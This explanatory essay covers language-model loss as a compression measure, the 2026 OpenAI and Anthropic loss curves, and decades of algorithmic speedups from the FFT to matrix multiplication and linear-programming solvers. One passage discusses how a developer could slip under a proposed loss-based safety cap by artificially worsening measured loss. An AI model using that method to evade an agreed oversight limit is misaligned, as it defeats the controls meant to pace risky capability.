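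| Data | Chinchilla: compressed size as share of original | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 8.3% | 32.3% (gzip) |
| Image patches | 43.4% | 58.5% (PNG) |
| Speech | 16.4% | 30.3% (FLAC) |

Chinchilla was trained almost entirely on text, yet it beat programs designed for images and sound. This is probably because it had learned to pick up patterns in the data it had just processed. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similarly bright, for example, and a model can detect this partway through a patch and use it to predict the rest. The text result is less surprising, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia and probably much of the test file.

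These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. When Delétang and colleagues included the model, the total came to about 14,000% of the Wikipedia file's original size. They also trained a model of only 3.2 million parameters on a tenth of the same text. It reduced the file to 17.0% of its original size, or 17.7% with the model included. That is much better than gzip but well behind nncp, the leader in Mahoney's table, which reached 10.7%. On images and speech, the small model's output was larger than the original.

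A large model can save more space than it takes up if it compresses enough data. Chinchilla saves 24 megabytes per gigabyte of text compared with nncp, so it would have to compress nearly six terabytes of text to make up for its 140 gigabytes of parameters. If the receiver already has the model for some other purpose, its size doesn't need to be counted.

The computing time still matters. A model of this kind needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, which is 140 billion for Chinchilla. A gigabyte of English is about 250 million tokens, so a chip sustaining 10¹⁵ operations per second would need almost ten hours to compress it, and the receiver would need at least as long to decompress it. Chinchilla's compressed file would be 240 megabytes smaller than gzip's, so it would arrive and be decompressed sooner only over a link slower than about 27,000 bits per second, roughly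 the speed of a mid-1990s modem.

### Compression and benchmark scores

The more important claim for AI is that models that compress text better are also more capable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) on 31 publicly available language models from various organisations. They measured capability as the average score on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. For each area, they had the models compress matching text: web pages, GitHub code and mathematical papers. The text was recent, so the models were unlikely to have seen it in training. They measured compression in bits per character, not per token, because different models divide text into different tokens.

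In each area the points lay close to a straight line. The correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95, which means that differences in compression account for about 90% of the variation in scores. The relationship held across models of different sizes and from different developers, so it goes beyond the familiar result that bigger models in the same series do better.

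The straight line must flatten at both ends, though, because scores can't exceed 100% and a model that has learned nothing still gets about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. Huang and colleagues caution that the relation may not apply to models too weak to have acquired the abilities being tested. It is also a correlation among models that mostly improved in every respect as their developers used more data and computing, so it doesn't show that lowering the loss by some narrow trick would make a model more capable. The study also tested models before the later training that now accounts for much of what they can do.

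### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki extended the comparison to far stronger models by publishing the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki also proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure when they agree on safety standards. According to a short overfeed.news summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

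Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its analysis. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. They fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. From a starting loss of about 0.9, code lengths shrank by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. The Hutter Prize record, set under strict limits on time and memory, has lately fallen by about 1% a year.

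Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the values, which fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, has since reached 0.237. An unreleased model from November scored 0.225.

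Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes in its summary of Kaplan's article. Anthropic's much lower losses therefore don't mean that its models compress better.

### How real the acceleration is

OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. A small test set matters less when every model is tested on the same files, because an unusually hard file raises all the scores, but it matters more if recent models were trained on similar files.

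Ord raised this second problem too, pointing out that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general progress. Some evidence against this comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 such models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice among them hardly affected the study's main result. OpenAI's internal code could still be unusual, but code in general seems to be a fair test.

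A subtler problem is that a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can distort comparisons of loss per token. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 10% fewer tokens, a model that uses the same number of bits for the whole file will have an 11% higher loss per token. If OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o probably compressed better than its score implies. The true decline before 2026 would then be steeper than 0.022 a year, and the acceleration smaller than sevenfold. Counting bits per character, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

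Even if the measurements are right, the bend may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that the bend fits what was already public. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then quickly used computing power it couldn't exploit before. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but thinks any other explanation has to improve on it and faults METR for leaving it out.

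If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than either line. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, or about 0.04 a year. That is twice METR's slow rate and a quarter of its fast one.

Anthropic's curve gives gw some support. The values above imply that loss fell by 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year from then until the unreleased November model. The recent rate is only about double the earlier one, and even that ratio is inflated because it compares an internal model with released ones. (METR left OpenAI's internal model out of its fit.) A few endpoints can't settle the matter, but Anthropic, which had no two-year stall like OpenAI's, shows at most a much gentler bend. This suggests that much of the sevenfold figure comes from how flat OpenAI's curve was before 2026.

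### Capability that loss doesn't register

Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, mostly through work done after pretraining. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI used it to train o1 and o3 to work through a problem in writing before answering. Loss measures the model before this stage, so it can't reflect the improvement.

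The table shows OpenAI's losses next to Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The figures come from 机器之心.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Bits saved relative to GPT-4o | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 0% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 0% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 0.2% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 3% | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 16% | 176.4 |

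GPT-4o and o3 compress almost equally well, yet their scores are 22 points apart. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 compresses better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The three Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279 also differed, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov estimated how much of language models' progress is not explained by lower loss. The study covered 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all of which had learned to reason step by step. Ivanov fitted their capability scores to two variables, the loss after pretraining and the release date, which together explained 90% of the variation. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace (margin of error 35% to 75%) would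 have continued without any improvement in compression. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

The split between the two kinds of training may also explain why OpenAI's capability scores did not accelerate nearly as much as the improvement in its loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from a later METR note that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens. If OpenAI's models improved before 2026 mainly by making better use of long written reasoning, and afterwards mainly through pretraining, their scores could have risen steadily while their loss first stayed flat and then dropped.

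These gaps are a problem for Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not pass each one until they can monitor their models well enough. In Ivanov's data, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Kaplan objects that a developer could stay under the cap by relying more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous, or by making the measured loss worse. Making the loss worse would cost almost nothing, according to 机器之心's account, because customers don't pay for low loss. A developer could, for instance, change how the last part of pretraining runs and recover any lost ability later. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that occurs, but it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

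### A factor of 1.3

The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is a modest gain in compression. It takes OpenAI's models from 1.43 bits per token to 1.10, so a million tokens of code would shrink from 179 kilobytes to 137. The new file would be 1.3 times smaller and arrive three milliseconds sooner over the laboratory's 100-megabit link. Capability grew by far more than 1.3 times, since the earlier model was the system behind the first version of ChatGPT and the later one produces new mathematics. That growth in ability would not bring a comparable increase in network speed.

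The logarithm explains part of the discrepancy. Savings per token add up over a passage, while the probabilities multiply. A saving of 0.23 per token comes to 23 over 100 tokens, so the newer model gives the passage that someone actually wrote a probability about ten billion (e²³) times higher. This isn't a multiple of capability either, since the calculation concerns one exact sequence of tokens and most tasks have many acceptable answers. But it shows that a small change in the average can reflect a large change in how well a model follows a long piece of work.

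The entropy floor also hides some of the improvement. Much of any program, such as the names its programmer chose, is unpredictable even to an expert, and no model can eliminate those bits. Nobody knows the real floor for OpenAI's test code, but if it were 0.6, an invented figure, then GPT-3.5 would have had 0.39 of avoidable error and the newer model 0.16, a reduction by a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.3.

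The compute-equivalent gain from a new training method, which researchers can also estimate from loss, is a third quantity and can be far larger than 1.3. None of these multiples can be used to predict which abilities appear at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's chart particular capabilities would appear. Pachocki nevertheless expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 was at 0.732. The company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at METR's fast rate, or about seventeen months at the slow rate. Reaching 0.70 would shrink the compressed code in its test set by another 4%.

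## How better algorithms reduce work

A better algorithm reduces the number of steps a computer takes, and the reduction can be much larger than compression usually achieves. A good method for searching a long list can take millions of times fewer steps than a naive one. But many algorithms have not improved for decades, and some of the most celebrated improvements have never made a program faster.

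### Counting steps

Suppose a computer has to find a name in a list of n names. If the list is unordered, the computer has to scan it, which takes up to n comparisons. If the list is alphabetical, the computer can compare the target with the middle name, discard the half that can't contain it, and repeat the process on the other half. This method, binary search, takes about log₂ n comparisons. For 100 names, that is about 6.6 comparisons, about 15 times fewer than a full scan. For 100 million names, it is about 26.6, nearly 4 million times fewer. Sherry and Thompson give the same range for the problem of finding the stored item nearest to a given one.

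Binary search needs a sorted list, and sorting takes about n log₂ n comparisons. For 100 million names, that is about as much work as 27 full scans. Sorting first therefore saves work for a company that answers queries all day, but not for someone looking up a single name.

Computer scientists write an algorithm's time complexity with a capital O. An algorithm takes O(n²) steps if, for some constant C and all large n, it never takes more than C × n². One simple way of alphabetising n file names takes ½(n² + n) steps, which is O(n²). The notation drops the ½ and the smaller term because neither affects how fast the count grows, but it can also drop a constant large enough to make an algorithm useless. The table shows how long a computer would take at a billion steps per second if every constant were 1.

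| Steps | n = 1 thousand | n = 1 million | n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | 10 nanoseconds | 20 nanoseconds | 30 nanoseconds |
| n | 1 microsecond | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
| n log₂ n | 10 microseconds | 20 milliseconds | 30 seconds |
| n² | 1 millisecond | 17 minutes | 32 years |
| n³ | 1 second | 32 years | 32 billion years |

Exponential algorithms are far worse, because each added item multiplies the number of steps. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) compares them to guessing the combination of a lock. One dial with ten digits has 10 combinations, four dials have 10,000, and fifty have 10⁵⁰. A computer 1,000 times as fast could manage only three more dials in the same time. If someone finds a polynomial algorithm, whose steps grow as a fixed power of the number of items, problems that no faster chip could have solved may become easy.

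One example is a problem from 1977, which is to find the run of consecutive days with the largest total in a list of n daily gains and losses. The obvious method adds up every run from scratch. There are about n²/2 runs with up to n numbers in each, so this takes O(n³) steps. Keeping a running total reduces the work to O(n²), because extending a run by a day then takes only one addition. Within two years of the first algorithm, researchers had found an O(n log n) method, and in 1982 Kadane found one that takes O(n).

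Kadane's program goes through the list once, keeping track of the largest total for any run that ends on the current day. If that total is negative, adding it to later days would only lower their total, so the program starts a new run with the next day. Otherwise it adds the next day's number to the total. The answer is the largest total it finds. For a list of a million days, the running time falls from 32 years to a millisecond.

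### The fast Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform takes n samples of a signal and calculates how strongly each of n frequencies is present. MRI scanners, audio codecs and mobile phones use it. Each of the n results is a weighted sum of all n samples, so calculating them separately takes about n² steps.

With four samples a, b, c and d, and with i standing for the square root of −1, the four results are:

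- a + b + c + d
- a − ib − c + id
- a − b + c − d
- a + ib − c − id

Calculating the four results one at a time takes 12 additions and subtractions. But the same pairs of samples recur, so the computer can first work out a + c, a − c, b + d and b − d, then use each of these twice. The first result is (a + c) + (b + d), the third is (a + c) − (b + d), and the other two are (a − c) − i(b − d) and (a − c) + i(b − d). This method takes eight additions and subtractions in total.

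The fast Fourier transform (FFT) applies this idea repeatedly. It separates the even-numbered samples from the odd-numbered ones, transforms each half, and combines the results. Combining takes n/2 operations called butterflies, each of which turns two numbers into two new ones. The computer can split each half's transform in the same way, so there are log₂ n stages. For a million samples, n² is a trillion and n log₂ n is 20 million, about 50,000 times fewer. The constant factors are small, so programs achieve most of this reduction in practice. James Cooley and John Tukey published the method in 1965, though Carl Friedrich Gauss probably found it first, according to *Numerical and analytical strategies to propagate correlated uncertainties* (2026).

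For sixty years, nobody improved on the FFT's n log n steps. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm with a slightly lower time complexity, so the FFT is no longer the fastest method "in some VERY theoretical sense" (Cook, 2026, *Faster Fourier Transform*). A month later, Yao and Liu (2026) proved in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* that O(n(log n)^0.99698) steps are enough. They checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. For a million samples, the lower exponent reduces the count by less than 1%, and the constant factor that O notation omits could easily outweigh that reduction.

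### Matrix multiplication

The gap between proven reductions in work and actual speedups is widest in matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in AI. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers gives another table with n² entries. The ordinary method computes each entry as the sum of n products, so it takes n³ multiplications in total.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use fewer. Let the first table have rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second have rows (e, f) and (g, h). The ordinary method calculates eight products to get the four entries ae + bg, af + bh, ce + dg and cf + dh. Strassen's method needs only seven:

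- P₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- P₂ = (c + d)e
- P₃ = a(f − h)
- P₄ = d(g − e)
- P₅ = (a + b)h
- P₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- P₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

Adding and subtracting these gives all four entries. For example, the top right entry is P₃ + P₅ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh.

The letters can also stand for blocks of a larger table, and the computer can multiply those blocks by the same method. Each doubling of n then multiplies the number of products by 7 instead of 8, so the total grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81.

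Schardl's test multiplied tables with 4,096 rows. The ordinary method takes 68.7 billion multiplications, and Strassen's method, applied all the way down to single numbers, takes 13.8 billion, about a fifth as many. But Strassen's method uses 18 additions and subtractions of blocks at each level, where the ordinary method uses 4. If the program switches to the ordinary method once the blocks are down to eight rows, total arithmetic, including additions and subtractions, falls from 137 billion operations to 54 billion, a factor of 2.5. Running time falls by even less, because the extra additions do little arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory.

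Theorists have concentrated on the exponent ω, the lowest power of n that any method can approach. The table gives some of the best values over time.

| Date | Method | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | Ordinary method | 3 |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 |
| 2025 | Refinements of Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | Further refinement, with AI help | 2.371177 |
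| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 |

Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) set the August record in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. Even for tables with a million rows, their lower exponent would cut the work by only 0.2% if the constants stayed the same. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the exponent by another 0.000018, and OpenAI's result surpassed both that same month.

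None of the methods since 1990 is practical. The constants in Coppersmith and Winograd's algorithm and its successors are so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no implementations. OpenAI's October proof establishes that methods approaching 2.25 exist, but doesn't construct one. It gives "no competitive finite matrix size", according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's mathematical results.

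Later that month, Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, worked out an explicit algorithm. It performs c multiplications of polynomials to obtain c + 2 products, at the price of slightly longer inputs, and repeats the trick many times. The exponent it can approach depends on c:

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 the exponent is 2.367, lower than every record before OpenAI's, and it falls towards 2.25 as c grows. But reaching these exponents takes so many repetitions that Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", the theorists' word for a method that would be useful only on inputs too large to exist.

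AI has also found schemes for multiplying small tables, and programmers can run these. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and revise programs, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 49, so the new scheme saves about 2% of the multiplications. Lean users confirmed the formula with computer algebra in a discussion recorded in the Zulip Chat Archive.

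The same system produced a larger gain in measured running time without reducing the number of multiplications. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide large matrix products into pieces that suit the company's chips. This made an important part of the software for training its Gemini models 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. Proofs about exponents don't cover such changes, but for now the changes matter more to people running programs.

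### A survey of 113 problems

The savings from better algorithms vary too widely to judge from a few famous cases: the FFT saves a factor of 50,000, while AlphaEvolve's formula saves 2%. In 2010 the US president's science advisers wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had vastly exceeded those from faster processors, but their only evidence came from solvers for linear programming, a method of planning under constraints. Sherry and Thompson set out to collect a broader sample.

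They compared the courses at 20 leading universities to identify 11 fields of computer science, including databases, cryptography and robotics. For each field, they chose one textbook from each decade since the 1960s where one existed, 57 in all. They included a problem if a textbook author had considered it important and at least one research paper had addressed it. This gave 113 problems, each with its own family of algorithms, eight on average. They reconstructed the history of each family from a total of 1,137 research papers.

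A new algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the family's worst-case time complexity, which is the growth in the number of steps for the least favourable input. By this standard the average family has had only 1.44 improvements. To get an annual rate, Sherry and Thompson divided the number of steps the original algorithm takes by the number the best one takes, and spread this ratio over the t years in which the family could have improved:

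annual rate = (old steps ÷ new steps)^(1/t) − 1

They compared the results with the average growth in processor benchmark scores from 1978 to 2017.

| Problem size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The figures rise with n, the number of items, because a lower time complexity saves more work on larger inputs. Replacing n² steps with n log₂ n cuts the work by a factor of 100 for a thousand items, 50,000 for a million and 33 million for a billion. The gains in the median algorithm family exceed those from hardware only at about a trillion items.

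The median also falls between two very different groups. Just under half of the families hardly improved, even on large inputs. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because their first algorithm took exponential time and a later one did not. For example, the first algorithm for finding the quickest way to arrange data for searching took exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to n³ steps, and T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced it to n log n the same year.

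As in that history, algorithms typically improve in large steps, often decades apart, whereas chips got steadily faster for decades. A family of algorithms that averaged 15% improvement a year may have made a single leap in 1975. Averaged over 1940 to 2019, the chance that an O(n) algorithm would replace an O(n²) one was about 0.5% a year. At that rate, a particular algorithm has about a 5% chance of making this leap within ten years. The pace has fallen since the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the families then known.

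### How far to trust the rates

Sherry and Thompson ignored constants in these calculations, which would exaggerate progress if newer algorithms tended to have larger ones. They checked whether this was the case by counting steps in the published descriptions. Counting sort, for example, takes O(n) steps, but its description has four loops over the data, so they counted 4n. They could do this for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. The gains with constants included were nearly identical to those without. In the families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants fell by 28% on average.

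This is good evidence that matrix multiplication is an exception. The evidence is weaker for the remaining 35% of families, because the most complicated algorithms tend to have the largest constants and descriptions whose steps are hardest to count. Step counts also leave out how well a program uses the hardware, which made a 385-fold difference in Schardl's timings of a single algorithm.

The choice of starting point matters more. In the problem of the best run of days, the total gain for a million items is a factor of a trillion, but a factor of a million comes from keeping a running total, which most programmers would probably have thought of immediately. The multiple is even less meaningful for the families that started with exponential time. Trying every possibility for a problem with 1,000 items can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with 302 digits. Nobody ever ran such a program, so nobody's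 work became faster by that factor. In these families, better algorithms made it possible to solve problems that were once out of reach, and an annual percentage doesn't express that well.

Other features of the method hide progress. By worst-case complexity, quicksort, one of the most widely used sorting algorithms, is no better than the crudest ones, because on unlucky inputs it too takes O(n²) steps. On typical inputs it takes O(n log n). The survey also covers only exact methods, so it misses progress in heuristics, which are rules that usually work but aren't guaranteed to. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through n cities. The known exact algorithms take exponential time, so the survey scores their progress as zero, yet heuristics routinely find routes within a few percent of the shortest, which would satisfy most delivery companies.

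The hardware baseline is high by current standards. The chip growth rates in Florida State University's slides compound to about 32% a year between 1978 and 2017, but had slowed to 3.5% by the end. An algorithm family that improved by 15% a year was slower than the long-run average for chips but much faster than their recent rate. Much of the progress in algorithms also dates from the 1970s, however, so the slowdown in chips favors algorithms less than these rates suggest.

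The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that, over the decades, textbook algorithms for large problems have improved about as much as processors have, though the gains vary enormously between problems. It gives little basis for assigning a typical annual rate of improvement to any particular algorithm.

### Memory

In a follow-up study, *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) examined whether algorithms had also come to need less memory. They covered more than 800 algorithms for 118 problems, nearly all of them from the earlier survey, and measured working memory, which excludes the space for the input and the answer. Only 14% of the papers included an analysis of memory use, so the researchers worked out most of the figures themselves.

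Nearly 80% of the families showed no improvement. Many had little room to improve, since for 84% of the problems the best algorithm needs working memory that grows no faster than the input. Algorithms for the other problems can run out of memory quickly. If an algorithm stores a number for every pair of items, 64,000 items fill a typical computer's 32 gigabytes of memory.

In the 20% of algorithm families that did improve, the gains generally outpaced those in the speed of memory chips, which has risen by only about 3% a year since 2000. Needing less memory can also make a program faster, because it may fit in the small, fast memory on the processor.

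For 17% of the problems, no single algorithm is best for both time and memory, and this share has been growing by about 1.8 percentage points a decade. For the problem of finding the best run of days, the O(n log n) algorithm needed slightly more memory than its slower predecessor. Kadane's algorithm then reduced both time and memory.

### Proved limits

No algorithm can solve the maximum subarray problem with a lower time complexity than Kadane's algorithm, which takes O(n) time. Any method has to read all n numbers, since an unread one might change the answer. A proven limit on how few steps any algorithm can take to solve a problem is called a lower bound.

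Better algorithms can reduce the work of sorting only up to a point. A list of n names can be in any of n! (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n) orders, and the computer has to find out which one it has been given. Each comparison of two names has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Sorting therefore takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is 18.49 million for a million names. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, never takes more than 18.95 million for a list that long, so no algorithm that works by comparing names can improve on its worst case by more than 2.5%.

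A lower bound applies only to algorithms limited to the operations its proof allows. Counting sort counts how often each value occurs instead of comparing items, so it sorts n whole numbers in a small range in only O(n) steps.

Rome and colleagues cite earlier work by Emily Liu and colleagues, who looked up the known lower bounds for the algorithms in Sherry and Thompson's database and found that 64% already had the best possible time complexity. This probably explains much of the slowdown since the 1970s. Sherry and Thompson also suggest that researchers found the easy improvements first or turned to approximate methods.

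For the other problems, the limits were often believed but not proved, and in late 2026 several of these beliefs turned out to be false. In October OpenAI published a method of multiplying two n-digit binary numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, which most experts had thought impossible. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026), one of the two mathematicians who found the n log n algorithm, calls the result "utterly ridiculous" but thinks it plausible.

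In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many conditional lower bounds. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions with up to three variables each. According to the hypothesis, the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. The new algorithms need fewer steps, but only on gigantic inputs.

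Majdoddin (2026, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*) calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's method beats the best earlier ones at counting solutions. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the published method beats them only above about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses. Majdoddin lowered this to about 2⁴²⁰, a 127-digit number and still far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. For general formulas, Majdoddin showed that no algorithm built on the same plan could beat the earlier methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so better constants alone can't make this approach usable.

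OpenAI then proved two new limits on 24 November. One is that the minimum number of steps for a Fourier transform is about n times the square root of log n. For a million samples, that would be at most 4.5 times fewer steps than the FFT takes, if the constants were equal. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the result counts gates in a circuit where each gate forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, and doesn't include the time a processor spends fetching those values.

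The other result is that 2.25 is the true exponent of matrix multiplication. Until then, nobody had ruled out 2, which is the lowest possible value because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that the exponent was 2.

Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If an algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, one could use it repeatedly to shrink a network of simple operations that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But OpenAI had proved separately that such networks can't shrink below a certain size, so the algorithm can't exist. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through two separate checking programs (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit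 bridge*, 2026).

The bound on these networks also led to a proof that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the input. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) cautions that this doesn't by itself prove that a program's running time must grow faster than its input.

At practical sizes, the matrix theorem doesn't rule out methods that need far fewer multiplications than Strassen's. OpenAI's paper, in a part that the Lean proof doesn't cover, gives a minimum of half of n^2.25 multiplications for tables with n rows. For 4,096 rows, this is 67 million, about a thousand times fewer than the ordinary method's 68.7 billion, while Strassen's method needs about a fifth as many as the ordinary method.

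## Separating algorithm gains from hardware gains in solvers, factoring and chess

Step counts show how much work a better algorithm could save. They don't show how much of the speed that users have gained over the years came from algorithms, because computers improved at the same time. The cleanest way to find out is to keep an old program and an old computer and time every combination of old and new. Suppose a program from 2000 and its successor from 2020 solve the same problem, with these invented times:

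| | Computer from 2000 | Computer from 2020 | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program from 2000 | 10,000 s | 500 s | 20 |
| Program from 2020 | 1,000 s | 25 s | 40 |
| Gain from software | 10 | 20 | 400 in total |

A researcher who compares the programs on the new computer will attribute a factor of 20 to the software, while one who uses the old computer will attribute a factor of 10. Both figures are correct, and they differ because programmers write for the hardware of their day. The newer program might use several cores, or need more memory than the old computer had, so it gains more from the new machine than the older program does. Old computers are hard to find, so most researchers run both programs on a new one, which tends to favor the newer program.

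Speedups are harder to measure on problems that the old program never finishes. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces some of the computer scientist João Marques-Silva's timings of logic solvers. A 1994 program had not solved the problem design_3 when the test stopped it after 1,800 seconds. A 1996 program solved it in 3.93 seconds. The speedup is therefore at least 458-fold and could be far larger, but an average that leaves out design_3 misses it entirely.

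A comparison of programs also combines gains from better methods with gains from better code for the same method. Schardl's timings of matrix multiplication showed how much the code alone can matter.

### Linear and integer programming

A linear program is the problem of finding the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints, when the cost and the constraints are all weighted sums. A factory might use one to decide how much of each product to make each week. The US president's science advisers based their 2010 claim about algorithms on a single production-planning model. They wrote that it would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. According to the passage quoted on economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, they attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms.

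The advisers credited the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, whose numbers match timings by Robert Bixby, a founder of the company behind the solver CPLEX. Bixby's model had about 400,000 constraints and 1.6 million variables. On one 2-gigahertz PC, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days and the February 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, making it about 43,500 times as fast. The figure for algorithms therefore comes from a proper test on a single machine, but the figure for hardware apparently doesn't. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 82 years, so someone apparently scaled the measured time by a round estimate of how much processors had improved. A typical 1988 workstation probably couldn't have held the model in memory.

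Several changes made the solver faster. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, with one dimension for each variable, and a best plan lies at a corner. The simplex method, which CPLEX used in 1988, moves from corner to neighbouring corner, lowering the cost. By 2003, CPLEX began by removing redundant constraints and variables. It could then run a "dual" form of simplex, which starts from a plan that costs too little to satisfy all the constraints and repairs it step by step. Better rules for choosing each step reduced the number of steps needed. CPLEX could also use an interior-point method instead, which cuts through the middle of the solid rather than following its edges. Each step also took less time, because programmers found better ways to exploit the small number of variables in a typical constraint.

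How much these changes help depends on the model. Across a large collection of linear programs, Bixby put the average gain from algorithms between 1988 and 2004 at a factor of about 3,300, less than a tenth of the gain on the planning model. The advisers used an example that had improved unusually fast, in a field where companies pay well for speed. Their example is good evidence that gains from algorithms can far exceed gains from hardware, but we can learn little from it about how often they do.

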